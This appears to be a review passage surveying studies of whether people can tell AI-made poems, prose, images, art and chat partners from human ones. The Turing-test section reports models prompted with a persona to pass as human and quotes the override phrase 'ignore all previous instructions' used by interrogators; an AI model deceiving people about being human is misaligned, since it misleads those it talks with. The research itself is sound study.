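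In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024), a computer scientist at New York University, disputed the claim that the AI poems are indistinguishable from human ones. He read the whole collection and found the AI poems formulaic. One of ChatGPT's Chaucer imitations was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49 AI poems, 42 were in four-line stanzas, nearly all in a plain alternating beat. Davis proposed classifying a poem as AI-written if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. This rule is right for about 88% of the AI poems and the same share of the human ones.

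He also questioned the choice of poets and readers. He thinks that none of these poets, except perhaps Chaucer, wrote for mass appeal, and that Longfellow, Kipling or Frost might have done better. Most participants knew little about poetry, and about 90% read it a few times a year or less.

Davis is right about the title, but his rule strengthens the finding about readers, because it shows that the poems contained a cue that was right about 88% of the time. Readers failed to use it or took it to mean the opposite. In Porter and Machery's data, 89% of the AI poems and 40% of the human ones rhymed throughout, yet readers were if anything more inclined to call a rhyming poem human. Readers who reported more experience did no better, but so few were regular readers that the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of real expertise. The objection about the choice of poets seems fair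 to me, and nobody has tested it.

The rule also mislabels some human poems as AI. When Davis tried it on an anthology of 702 human poems, it was right 85% of the time, so it labeled roughly one in seven as AI. In the original set, its mistakes included all five sonnets by Shakespeare.

Davis thinks that readers would have scored very high if they had first seen five examples of each kind. Jakesch's participants did not improve even though they got feedback after every answer, but later evidence supports Davis. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and colleagues showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and asked which was human. Participants who got feedback after each pair became more accurate. Those who got no feedback until the end made the most errors when they felt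 most confident. Participants started with mistaken ideas about how rigid in style and how readable AI text would be, and feedback helped correct those ideas.

Two differences between the experiments may account for the different results. Milička's readers saw a labelled example of both human and machine text after every pair, while Jakesch's readers saw one profile at a time. Jakesch's models had also been trained on thousands of profiles from the same website, which probably removed many of the differences a reader could have learned to spot.

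### Models trained on whole books

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon found that fine-tuning greatly changed readers' preferences. They paid 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors, among them Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024, received the same instructions as the writers, including 20 sample passages by the author being imitated. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own passages.

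The trained writers strongly preferred the human passages for both style (odds ratio 0.16) and quality (0.13). An odds ratio of 1 means no preference, and one below 1 favours the human passages. General readers had no preference on style (1.06) but favoured the AI passages on quality (1.82). They also agreed with one another much less than the trained writers did.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Both groups now preferred the AI passages. The trained writers had a 74% chance of choosing the AI passage for style and a 58% chance for quality, and the general readers had chances of 80% and 70%. Fine-tuning had removed some of the features the trained writers disliked, such as a high density of clichés. Before fine-tuning, the trained writers had marked down passages that detection software scored as typical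 of AI, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that penalty. Afterwards, clichés accounted for almost none of it.

A blind quiz in *The New York Times*, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, had a similar result. More than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues is limited because the human writers were imitating someone else's style to a detailed brief, which novelists don't usually do, and because a 450-word passage cannot show whether a model could keep a whole novel coherent.

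Chakrabarty's readers said which passage was better, not who had written it, so the study did not measure either kind of error. But readers seem to treat the two questions as nearly the same. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations*, gave 15 avid readers the first 30 or so pages of recent French, Polish and Japanese novels in two English versions. One was the published translation, and the other came from a system in which two 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, checked and revised each other's work.

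In 28 of 30 comparisons, readers took the version they preferred to be the human one, including all 11 cases in which they preferred the AI's. They identified the AI version in 17 of the 30, and when they had read only one version they were right 34 times out of 60. Eight of their 20 very confident guesses were wrong. With so few comparisons, a real accuracy of about 70% could still produce 17 out of 30, so the study does not show that avid readers have no skill, but it does show that their preferences were a poor guide to the source. When they compared the versions side by side in 300-word passages, they chose the human translation 522 times out of 772, so quality did give some indication of the source. But a reader who equates good writing with human writing will misjudge the human translations that are dull and the AI passages that are good.

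### The signs that readers look for now

Ferstler's readers also explained their guesses. Those who pointed to concrete problems did best. Six of the nine who mentioned an over-literal rendering had correctly identified the AI version. Five of the seven who mentioned voice or emotional tone had guessed wrong, because they found the human translation flat or mechanical. Readers who relied on general beliefs about AI, such as that em dashes are a classic sign of it or that it avoids swearing, were right in five cases and wrong in five. Participants in Jakesch's earlier study were also slightly more likely to call a profile human if it contained swear words, although swearing was not a reliable sign of who had written it.

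Readers disagree about the signs of AI writing. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, collected 74 surveys from school and university students in Vermont, more than 90% of whom thought they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something. Some students said AI writing is flowery and uses uncommon words, while others called it plain and simple. Some took mistakes as a sign of AI, and others took a lack of mistakes as one. The most consistent complaint was that AI is neutral and unemotional, but Wikipedia editors explaining why they had marked articles as AI-generated complained of a promotional and over-enthusiastic tone.

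Morgenstern and colleagues argue that people suspect a machine when a text seems wrong for its setting. Readers expect friends to have opinions and encyclopedias not to, so the same neutral paragraph looks machine-written in a text message and human-written on Wikipedia. The researchers did not check whether AI wrote any of the texts. But if they are right, someone who writes too formally for the occasion may be mistaken for a machine, regardless of how AI actually writes.

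People can also call a text AI-generated to say that it is bad. When Morgenstern's students read a short exchange in which one person answers another with "this feels very chatgpt", some took the remark as a put-down rather than a claim about who wrote the message. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, found a similar use among 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers. Reviewers who suspected AI complained more than others about shallow content, and some used "AI-generated" as shorthand for generic writing. Others had concrete evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist. Suspicion appeared in 35% of the critical reviews of books about generative AI and in under 6% for every other category, possibly because the topic made readers think of AI, or because more of those books were AI-written.

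The em dash is the best-known current sign of machine writing, but how well it identifies machine text depends largely on the model. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked twelve models for essays on everyday topics and counted the em dashes. GPT-4.1, from 2025, used 10.6 per 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, while GPT-5.4 used 1.4 and two of Meta's Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1. On these figures, an em dash is weak evidence of GPT-4.1 and, if anything, evidence against GPT-5.4. An instruction to write plain prose without formatting cut Claude's rate to 0.2, so users could easily hide the sign.

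Em dashes have become more common in published writing. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, counted them in the discussion sections of 69,632 medical preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 4.2% of these sections contained at least one. The share stayed at about 4% through 2023, then rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. The share did not rise in sections such as acknowledgements, where writers have little reason to ask for AI help. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports a rise in congressional press releases too.

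Czuma warns that the trend cannot show that any particular paper was written by AI. If AI caused the whole increase, roughly one in five of the 2025 papers with an em dash would have had one anyway. A reviewer who treated the em dash as proof of AI use would wrongly accuse those authors, and would miss AI-written papers without one.

Readers also mention stock words and phrases as signs of AI writing. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares models' continuations of texts with people's and lists the words that the models overuse, which in English include "crucial", "align" and "revitalize". Signs like these are valid when nobody has edited the output. *SV-Detect* (2026) tested a program that used only visible surface features, such as em dashes, curly quotation marks, bold type and lists. Given one AI text and one human text at random, it would rank the AI text as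 more machine-like between 76% and 91% of the time, depending on the collection. Dibia notes that people who use chatbots daily for their own writing also do well with such cues.

*A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) tested 284 features of language on 30 models and ten kinds of text, from news to stories. A detector using all the features worked well, even on kinds of text and models that were not in its training data, including GPT-5.6 Sol from 2026. The usefulness of most individual features depended on the model and the kind of text. Only measures of vocabulary variety held up across both, and readers can't easily judge that by eye.

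Some cues seem to have changed direction since Jakesch's experiments:

- **Repetition** marked AI in the GPT-2 and GPT-3 profiles. In persuasive texts by newer models, *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) reports that low repetition of words marks AI. The measures differ, since Jakesch relied on people's impressions and the later study on a word count, so the comparison is loose.
- **Length** made Jakesch's readers think of a human author. In *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025), people judging themes that clinicians and language models had drawn up found longer ones more AI-like, whatever their source (a correlation of 0.34). That suspicion fits Zhao's GPT-4 answers better than the GPT-5 ones.
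- **Sincere, self-revealing language** also suggested a human to Jakesch's readers, although it made no reliable difference. In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026), AI texts often scored above 90 on a software measure of such language, more than human texts did. A reader who still trusts the cue is now likely to be wrong more often than right.

Mistakes point to a human writer on average, but polished text is harder to assess because many people now write a draft themselves and ask AI to correct it. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that text AI writes from scratch has a consistent style, while human text edited by AI does not. Such edited text cannot be cleanly classified as human or AI, and its lack of mistakes does not indicate whose ideas and sentences it contains.

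### People who write and talk like AI

A sign of AI also becomes less reliable if people adopt it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes research on about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", rose abruptly after its release. The researchers compared the rise with an estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT, and attributed the increase to the model.

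Speech is better evidence than writing of whether people's own vocabulary has changed. An increase in "delve" in scientific abstracts may only mean that more authors are pasting in AI text. By one estimate, at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024 had been processed with a language model. Speakers may also read from AI-written scripts, but this is less likely in conversation. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) examines unscripted spoken English and finds that most AI-associated words became more common after 2022, though the rise was moderate and much less sharp than in writing.

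As more people start using "delve," anyone who treats the word as a sign of AI writing could falsely accuse more of them. It is less certain that AI caused the spread of "delve" and similar words. Many of them were already becoming more common before ChatGPT existed, so the models may have picked up a trend and amplified it. Settling the question would require following the same speakers for years and recording how much AI text they read and how their vocabulary changed.

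## Experiments with photographs, paintings and music

Photographs should be easier to judge than text, because a single mistake, such as an impossible shadow, a wrong reflection or an extra finger, can show that a machine made the image. In most tests they are, by a modest margin.

Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed one week of an online quiz that Microsoft ran in August 2024. About 12,500 players made some 287,000 judgements of single pictures and got 62% right. Most of the AI pictures came from diffusion models of 2023 and 2024, such as DALL·E 3 and Midjourney v6. The researchers mixed obvious fakes with convincing ones.

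Players' 62% accuracy was lower than the roughly 67% they would have scored by answering "AI" every time, because about two thirds of the pictures they saw were AI-generated. Roca and colleagues compare the result to flipping a coin, which would be a fair comparison only if half the pictures were fake. Players recognised 63% of the AI pictures and about 59% of the photographs, the latter figure calculated from the published totals.

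Four other tests used different pictures and got quite different results. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, 2025) tested pictures of people from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly on 50,444 participants, by far the largest sample. Velásquez-Salamanca, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (*Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images*, 2025) typed a descriptive phrase into a stock-photo library, gave the same phrase to three generators in March 2024, and showed the results to 161 people. Högemann, Betke and Thomas (*What you see is not what you get anymore*, 2025) showed 104 German speakers landscapes, buildings and interiors with no people in them. Pavão (*We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, 2025) took photographs of men and women from a large web collection and used the photographs'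 captions as prompts for Midjourney v7, a 2025 model. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results.

| Test | Pictures | Photographs called real | AI pictures called real | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamali and colleagues | People | 74% | 24% | 1.35 |
| Velásquez-Salamanca and colleagues | Portraits, landscapes, everyday scenes, objects | 78% | 39% | 1.06 |
| Högemann and colleagues | Landscapes, buildings, interiors | 59% | 32% | 0.70 |
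| Roca and colleagues | Mixed | 59% | 37% | 0.56 |
| Pavão | People | 56% | 48% | 0.19 |

The last column is calculated from the group percentages beside it. Judges had some skill in all five tests, but almost none in Pavão's.

### Why the results differ so much

Pavão's test was the hardest partly because the pictures were hand-picked. Pavão defends this by arguing that people who post AI portraits do the same. Roca's mixture better represents typical AI pictures, flaws included. But Pavão also used the newest generator in the table, so the two studies can't separate the effect of selection from that of a year of technical progress.

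Comparisons within a single study are cleaner. In Högemann's, the same people judged five pictures from each of five freely available models. They recognised 87% of the pictures from Kolors and 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev, both 2024 models. (The study's abstract gives 63.7% as the share of AI images that people identified, but that figure covers the photographs too. For AI images alone it was about 68%.)

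The FLUX.1-dev result amounts to AI hyperrealism. Participants judged its pictures to be real 71% of the time, but real photographs only 59% of the time. The more confident they were about a FLUX.1-dev picture, the more often they were wrong. Högemann and colleagues acknowledge that five pictures are too few to say much about the model, but the result shows that the effect can occur with pictures of places too.

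Two kinds of picture fooled Roca's players more than half the time. One was faces from GANs, the older technology behind Miller's experiment, so an old generator can still be among the hardest to detect. The other was inpainted photographs, in which software replaces one object in a real photograph with a generated one. These are a slightly unfair test, because a player who calls one real is right about most of it, but a careful forger might work this way.

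It is unclear whether images of people are easier to judge than images of scenery. Roca's players did best on people (about 65% correct) and worst on landscapes and cities (about 59%), according to the Japanese site Mynavi News (2025). Högemann and colleagues cite one earlier study with a similar result and another in which 1,276 participants did worse on faces (46.6%) than on landscapes (54.4%).

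Velásquez-Salamanca's results may partly explain the confusion. Her participants recognised only 54% of the AI portraits but 66% of the AI landscapes, which makes portraits look harder to judge. But they also accepted 80% of the real portraits as real, and only 68% of the real landscapes. Their sensitivity was nearly the same for both (d′ of 0.94 and 0.88), but they tended to judge portraits real and showed almost no such bias for landscapes (c of −0.36 and −0.04). The study used only two real pictures of each type, so this is suggestive at best, but reporting only the share of AI images recognised would have made a difference in bias look like a difference in skill.

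The same participants rated how realistic each picture looked, from one to five. Photographs averaged 4.22 and AI images 3.58, so the AI images looked less real on average, even though participants judged 39% of them to be human-made. The two answers aren't independent, because participants gave both for every picture, and someone who had just called a picture AI would be unlikely to rate it completely realistic.

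### Flaws, and pictures that look too good

Högemann's participants could explain why they thought a picture was AI-generated. In 511 comments about pictures that were actually AI-generated, they mentioned style 190 times, mostly odd or over-smooth textures. They mentioned things that made no sense, such as implausible plants, 178 times, physics 82 times and geometry 78 times. One participant noticed that a window should have reflected a palm tree but didn't. Participants left only 35 comments about pictures from FLUX.1-dev, and in several they complained that everything was too clean or neatly arranged.

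Högemann and colleagues analysed only the comments on AI pictures, so their study doesn't show how often people wrongly dismissed real photographs as "too perfect". Roca's results suggest that this happens a lot. Only three of the more than 1,000 pictures in the quiz had success rates below 20%, and all three were real photographs from the US national archives. The hardest, which players judged correctly only 12.6% of the time, showed American troops in Afghanistan, with strange light and helicopter blades that a fast shutter had frozen in mid-air.

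Roca and colleagues think the public has learned the glossy look of popular generators and now takes it as a sign that an image is AI-generated. The AI pictures that fooled most players looked realistic but amateur. If they are right, people who rely on this cue will tend to mistake professional photographs for AI images, and AI images made to look like bad snapshots for real photographs.

Visible mistakes, such as an impossible hand, are a much better cue, but they only help people identify AI images. Participants in Kamali's study recognised some AI images up to 99% of the time because the flaws were obvious. No photograph was correctly identified more than 92% of the time, and Kamali and colleagues point out that a photograph rarely contains anything that proves it real. Finding no mistakes is therefore only weak evidence that an image is a photograph.

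Finding mistakes also takes time. Pavão's participants spent about seven seconds on each picture. Their quick answers were close to guesses, and their slow ones were better. But the study didn't assign viewing times, so careful people may just be better at the task. When Kamali's team did limit viewing time, accuracy fell.

### Paintings and digital art

Readers took ChatGPT's poems for human work more often than they did poems by people. Generated paintings have come close to the same result, but the evidence that they have reached it is weak.

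In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, Grassini and Koivisto (2024) showed 201 British adults 20 pictures from Midjourney v4, a 2022 model, and 20 by human artists, in five styles from Impressionism to traditional Japanese art. Participants placed each picture on a scale from 0 (most likely human) to 100 (most likely AI). The AI pictures averaged 41.7 and the human ones 43.3, so participants rated the AI pictures very slightly more human. When the researchers allowed for differences between individual pictures, the gap was well within what chance would produce, which suggests that viewers couldn't tell the two kinds apart.

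Participants did prefer the AI pictures, which scored 59.2 out of 100 for liking, against 47.3 for the human works. But the comparison was unfair to the human works. Grassini and Koivisto reran their prompts until the results were acceptable, whereas they picked the human works from an image search without regard to beauty, cropped them to squares and added visual noise to even out the quality. They say the result applies only to these pictures. This problem does not undermine another finding, that participants liked a picture less the more strongly they suspected a machine had made it, whatever its true source.

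In other experiments, people mistook machine work for human work, but without hyperrealism. Viewers in *Eyes can tell* (2023) correctly identified 68% of human paintings but only 43% of AI ones. They also looked longer at the paintings they took to be human, though they didn't rate them any higher. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (Gajewska, 2025), 46 Polish master's students in cognitive and computer science did no better than chance in some conditions. The AI images came from DALL·E 2, a 2022 model, and its maker, OpenAI, had already selected most of them to post on social media.

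Averages can hide hyperrealism in individual works. Huang, Shen and Gan (2026), in *Judging AI-generated paintings*, paired six historical paintings with close imitations by Stable Diffusion 3.5, a 2024 model, and asked 356 people to pick the AI version in each pair. They were right 54.9% of the time overall, and 86% were right about Frans Hals's *The Merry Drinker*. But 67% picked Grant Wood's original *American Gothic* as the AI version, and 60% made the same mistake with a sixteenth-century portrait by Giovanni Battista Moroni.

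Huang and colleagues suggest that Hals's loose, irregular brushwork looked human beside the smoother copy, while Wood's hard outlines and stiff, frontal figures looked machine-made. This is a guess they made by studying the pictures afterwards, but it fits the results for photographs, where polish also made human work more likely to be mistaken for a machine's.

### The 2024 art test

In the autumn of 2024 Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to sort 50 pictures into human and AI, and more than 11,000 took part. He describes how he chose the pictures in *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* (2024). The 24 human works ran from fifteenth-century panels to digital illustration. The 26 AI pictures came from skilled hobbyists and other AI artists, and Alexander threw out any with garbled text or misshapen hands. He also avoided DALL·E's house style and human works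 that would be easy to identify, such as pop art or paintings of tangled bodies. The test is therefore a good measure of whether people can tell human style from machine style, but it doesn't show well how they would do with the pictures in their feeds.

The median score was 60%. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the answers in *Beauty Is Human* and found that respondents judged 63% of the human pictures and 42% of the AI ones to be human, a d′ of about 0.5.

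Respondents judged pictures by style, although Alexander had warned them not to because each style included both human and machine-made pictures. After adjusting for the actual mix, he found that they behaved as if 75% of the nineteenth-century paintings were human but only 31% of the digital art was. They called every Impressionist picture human except a village scene by Paul Gauguin, which was the only one a human had painted.

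People's taste also misled them, because they were more likely to call a picture human if it was their favourite. Among the 9,152 people who had named a favourite and judged its source, Chen and colleagues found that 77% called it human, while everyone else called the same pictures human 55% of the time. After allowing for each person's general leaning towards either answer and each picture's general look, being someone's favourite raised the chance of a "human" answer by 22 percentage points. The effect was the same size for AI and human pictures and appeared for all 50.

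Liking a picture didn't indicate that a person had made it, since 56% of the favourites were AI-made, slightly more than the AI share of the other pictures. Even among the respondents most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of those who did believed that a person had made it. These respondents were also the most accurate group overall, at 64%, so they weren't careless.

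As with the poems, the data can't show whether people liked a picture first or decided on its source first, and probably both happen. Respondents chose their favourite after making all their judgements, but the same link between preference and judged source appeared when Porter and Machery's readers rated each poem before judging its source. In an older image study that Chen and colleagues describe, the order of the two questions made no difference.

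### Hands, brushwork and soul

Alexander's respondents also reported their main strategy, and Chen and colleagues compared how well each one worked. The differences were small. People who looked for odd textures got 62.3% right, and those who looked for small errors, such as in hands, got 61.9%. People who assumed good or creative art was human got 59.3%, and those who looked for themes a person would paint got 58.9%. Respondents who treated technical brilliance as a sign of AI got 58.5%, and those who treated it as a sign of a human got 58.7%, so it appears not to have helped either group.

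Looking for errors was the best approach by a small margin, even though Alexander had removed the worst ones. It still depends on the viewer knowing what an error is. Some respondents insisted that the anatomy in Savoldo's *The Mourning of Christ* (1515) was bad enough to prove it was AI-generated. And 60% said AI had made Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer*. The painting's most prominent lettering looks like gibberish but is Homer's name in Greek, and Alexander had left the painting in because he was curious how people would treat the lettering.

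Only 1.7% of nearly 50,000 explanations mentioned a picture's soul, beauty or meaning, while 13.9% mentioned technical signs such as hands. People who praised a picture in those terms had answered "human" 80% of the time, compared with 22% for people who called a picture generic or soulless. Chen and colleagues sorted the comments by keyword, which is a crude method. Still, preferring a picture influenced answers just as strongly among people who said they were checking for errors as among those who said they relied on quality, so people seem to rely on their preferences without mentioning it, and perhaps without noticing.

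An artist friend of Alexander's gave a more useful version of the quality cue. She objected to *Ancient Gate*, an AI picture of a painted ruin, because its ornaments didn't look like worn-down versions of anything. She said a human painter who doesn't know what a detail should be leaves it vague. Only 9% of the people who hadn't picked the picture as their favourite took it for human, though Alexander had thought it well camouflaged. Professional artists scored 66% on the whole test, which suggests that artistic training helps a bit.

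### Music and video

The music study that Chen and colleagues describe measured only how often people mistake human work for machine output. Shank and colleagues played two groups of about 150 listeners 20 excerpts each, a different genre for each group, and asked whether a person or an AI had composed them. People had composed all of them, so every answer of "AI" was wrong. Listeners gave lower ratings to the pieces they attributed to AI. Since they judged the source before they rated the music, suspicion may have lowered their ratings, but in either case a composer whose piece people don't enjoy is more likely to be taken for a machine. The experiment included no AI music, so it can't show how often listeners would mistake generated songs for human work.

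Most video tests have found accuracy near chance. In a 2021 experiment that Gajewska cites, people judging whether footage was real or a deepfake (a manipulated video) were right about 58% of the time, and they overestimated their ability. A study of 1,276 people that Högemann and colleagues cite covered pictures, sound, silent video and video with sound, and found 51% accuracy overall. Both studies predate the video generators of 2026, and there is no reason to expect people to do better against those.

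### Why art is different

A photograph is supposed to show something that was in front of a camera, so a viewer can ask whether the scene was possible. A painting doesn't have to show a possible scene. Shadows may fall the wrong way because the painter preferred them that way, and a badly drawn arm may only mean that Savoldo drew arms poorly. A viewer can also compare a portrait photograph with the range of real human faces, but there is no equivalent range of possible paintings or tunes.

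Viewers rely on their beliefs about what people make. They assume that oil paintings come from people, that digital images come from machines, and that a picture they love must be a person's work. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (2025) reviews experiments in which viewers tended to credit figurative paintings to humans and abstract ones to AI. Such beliefs may once have been roughly true, but an image generator can produce an Impressionist river scene as easily as a neon car.

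Outside an experiment, people rarely have to judge a painting from its surface alone. In *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, Lantz reports the critic Max Read's objection that Alexander's quiz tested reactions to a series of image files without any context. Read is right, and his objection limits what the quiz can show about art in galleries, where a work comes with a name and a history, or about an artist who can draw in front of a witness. The objection matters much less for a picture that someone has reposted online without saying where it came from.

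## Live conversations with a person and a machine

Someone in a conversation can ask another question, unlike someone judging a poem or a picture, who has only the work to go on. In typed chats of a few minutes, this has helped people catch machines less than one might expect.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports in full the experiments from their 2025 preprint and adds a longer replication. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as a "witness" who answers the questions.

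The interrogator chatted by text with another participant and an AI system, side by side on a split screen, and knew that exactly one was human. Both tried to persuade the interrogator that they were the person. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to their length so that speed would not give it away. After five minutes, or sooner if they were ready, interrogators chose which one they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, which typically had eight messages and lasted about four minutes.

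Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 (2025) and LLaMa-3.1-405B (2024) with two sets of instructions each. In the plain set, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. The other set added the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and doesn't try very hard to seem human. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) reproduces the wording. Jones and Bergen chose this persona and these two models because they did best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models.

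The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. The 15-minute games came later, with new participants from Prolific.

| System | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 (2025) with persona | Not tested | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
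| GPT-4.5, plain instructions | 28% | 42% | Not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain instructions | 26% | 47% | Not tested |
| ELIZA (1960s) | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o (2024), plain instructions | 17% | 25% | Not tested |

Across both groups in the five-minute games, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human 73% of the time, LLaMa with the persona 56%, GPT-4.5 without it 36% and ELIZA 23%. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were making an effort. A score near 50% could mean that they weren't trying, but careless interrogators would also have chosen ELIZA about half the time.

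Whenever a machine won a game, the interrogator also mistook a real person for a machine. This happened in 479 of the 1,023 games across all systems, while the person was in the chat trying to show that they were human. For the games against GPT-4.5 with the persona, the forced-choice formula gives a d′ of about −0.86, compared with −0.49 for Miller's faces.

Jones and Bergen attribute this to interrogators comparing each witness with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave. A program with the right instructions may fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. People also differ from one another, so interrogators would probably favour one witness even if both were human. The researchers add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play a shy 19-year-old who uses slang.

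### What interrogators asked, and what worked

In 61% of games, interrogators made small talk about things like the witness's day or job, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked outright whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined.

The interrogators gave similar reasons. The most common, at 27%, were about style, such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase, and another 23% were about how the conversation flowed. Many interrogators could say only that one witness felt right.

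Interrogators were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to override a model's instructions ("ignore all previous instructions"). Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen point out that these models learn from text full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can easily produce similar ones.

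Interrogators were most often right when they judged witnesses by how they handled questions, such as always replying with another question, or by what they didn't know. One interrogator chose a witness as the human because that witness had failed to answer something that "any AI should know". Lack of knowledge is a fairly good sign of a person, unless a model has instructions to seem ignorant. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won because they made mistakes like those humans make.

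Interrogators' beliefs about AI also helped ELIZA pass as human. Some judged it to be a person because it was sarcastic, or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Those cues are a reasonable way to tell a person from a polite modern assistant, but they fail with a 1960s program that doesn't behave like one.

The odd remarks and jailbreaks are unproven as a method, because few interrogators tried them and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Students were more accurate than Prolific participants with all but one of the strategies, which suggests that accuracy depended on the person asking as well as the question.

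### Longer games and stricter tests

Critics of these results usually say that five minutes is too short. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) set no time limit. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, 37 interrogators each chatted with a person and with GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model, for as long as they liked. All but one identified the machine. They took about 14 minutes on average. Temtsin and colleagues argue that a five-minute limit discourages interrogators from questioning the witnesses properly.

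They also ran Turing's benchmark, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Interrogators picked out the man in 16 of 37 games (43%), which is close to chance. So the machine did far worse than a human impostor and failed by Turing's own standard.

Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games partly address this objection. Interrogators could not stop early, and conversations typically ran to 22 messages. They still picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, only just reliably above chance, and LLaMa 56% of the time, which was not reliably above chance. Temtsin and colleagues recommend a limit of 14 to 23 minutes for a test scored against chance, so the replication's 15 minutes is near the short end of their range.

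Extra time may have helped a little. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa's share fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either change could be chance, and the short and long games had different participants, but both changes were in the same direction. The drop from GPT-4.5's 76% to GPT-5's 59% is weaker evidence about the effect of time, because the model changed too. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then.

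Time can't explain most of the gap between the two studies. GPT-4-Turbo won one game in 37, a worse record than ELIZA's, which suggests that something other than the model's ability gave it away. The most likely cause is its instructions, which were to write in formal language, make frequent grammatical errors, and pause before answering. A language model can't pause by itself. Jones and Bergen's persona was casual throughout, and their software handled the pauses. Even so, the older result is a warning that "AI passes the Turing test" is true only of particular models with particular instructions.

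### The persona

Temtsin and colleagues also objected to the personas in earlier tests by Jones and Bergen. They thought one of these, a young character who uses slang, makes spelling mistakes and doesn't take the game seriously, strongly resembled the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Goostman had passed the Turing test, but judges may have forgiven its poor answers because of the character it played.

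Jones and Bergen reply that a trick of this kind might stop a machine from failing but could not make it win, because in the three-party game it has to seem more human than a real person. This isn't quite convincing. If interrogators judge by style, a program can win by style even against a real person. More than a quarter of the reasons interrogators gave were about style, and ELIZA won nearly a quarter of its games with very little besides style.

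They argue more convincingly that every program needs instructions of some sort, and that developers could train the same manner into a model. Bergen says the models can appear human but are less able to work out what that would take. The objection therefore matters a good deal if the test is supposed to measure intelligence, but much less if the concern is deception, because a swindler can write a persona as easily as a researcher can.

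### Unpractised judges and common ground

Jones and Bergen's interrogators were ordinary people who got no feedback between rounds and no extra pay for correct answers. Their age, knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use did not consistently predict accuracy. But *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that experienced judges and people familiar with language models did better in earlier work. Feedback also helped Milička's readers judge written passages, so Jones and Bergen's figures may understate how well people could learn to tell humans from machines.

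Knowing something about the other person might help as well. The students could ask each other about campus lunch spots, which may be why they did better than the Prolific participants. They still picked GPT-4.5 with the persona, rather than a fellow student, as the human 69% of the time.

A shared language and culture did not help judges in Finland beat chance either. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes 36 games in which the researchers had expected Finnish judges to do so, but the final verdicts were 17 right, 16 wrong and three undecided. With so few games, the test could have missed a modest skill.

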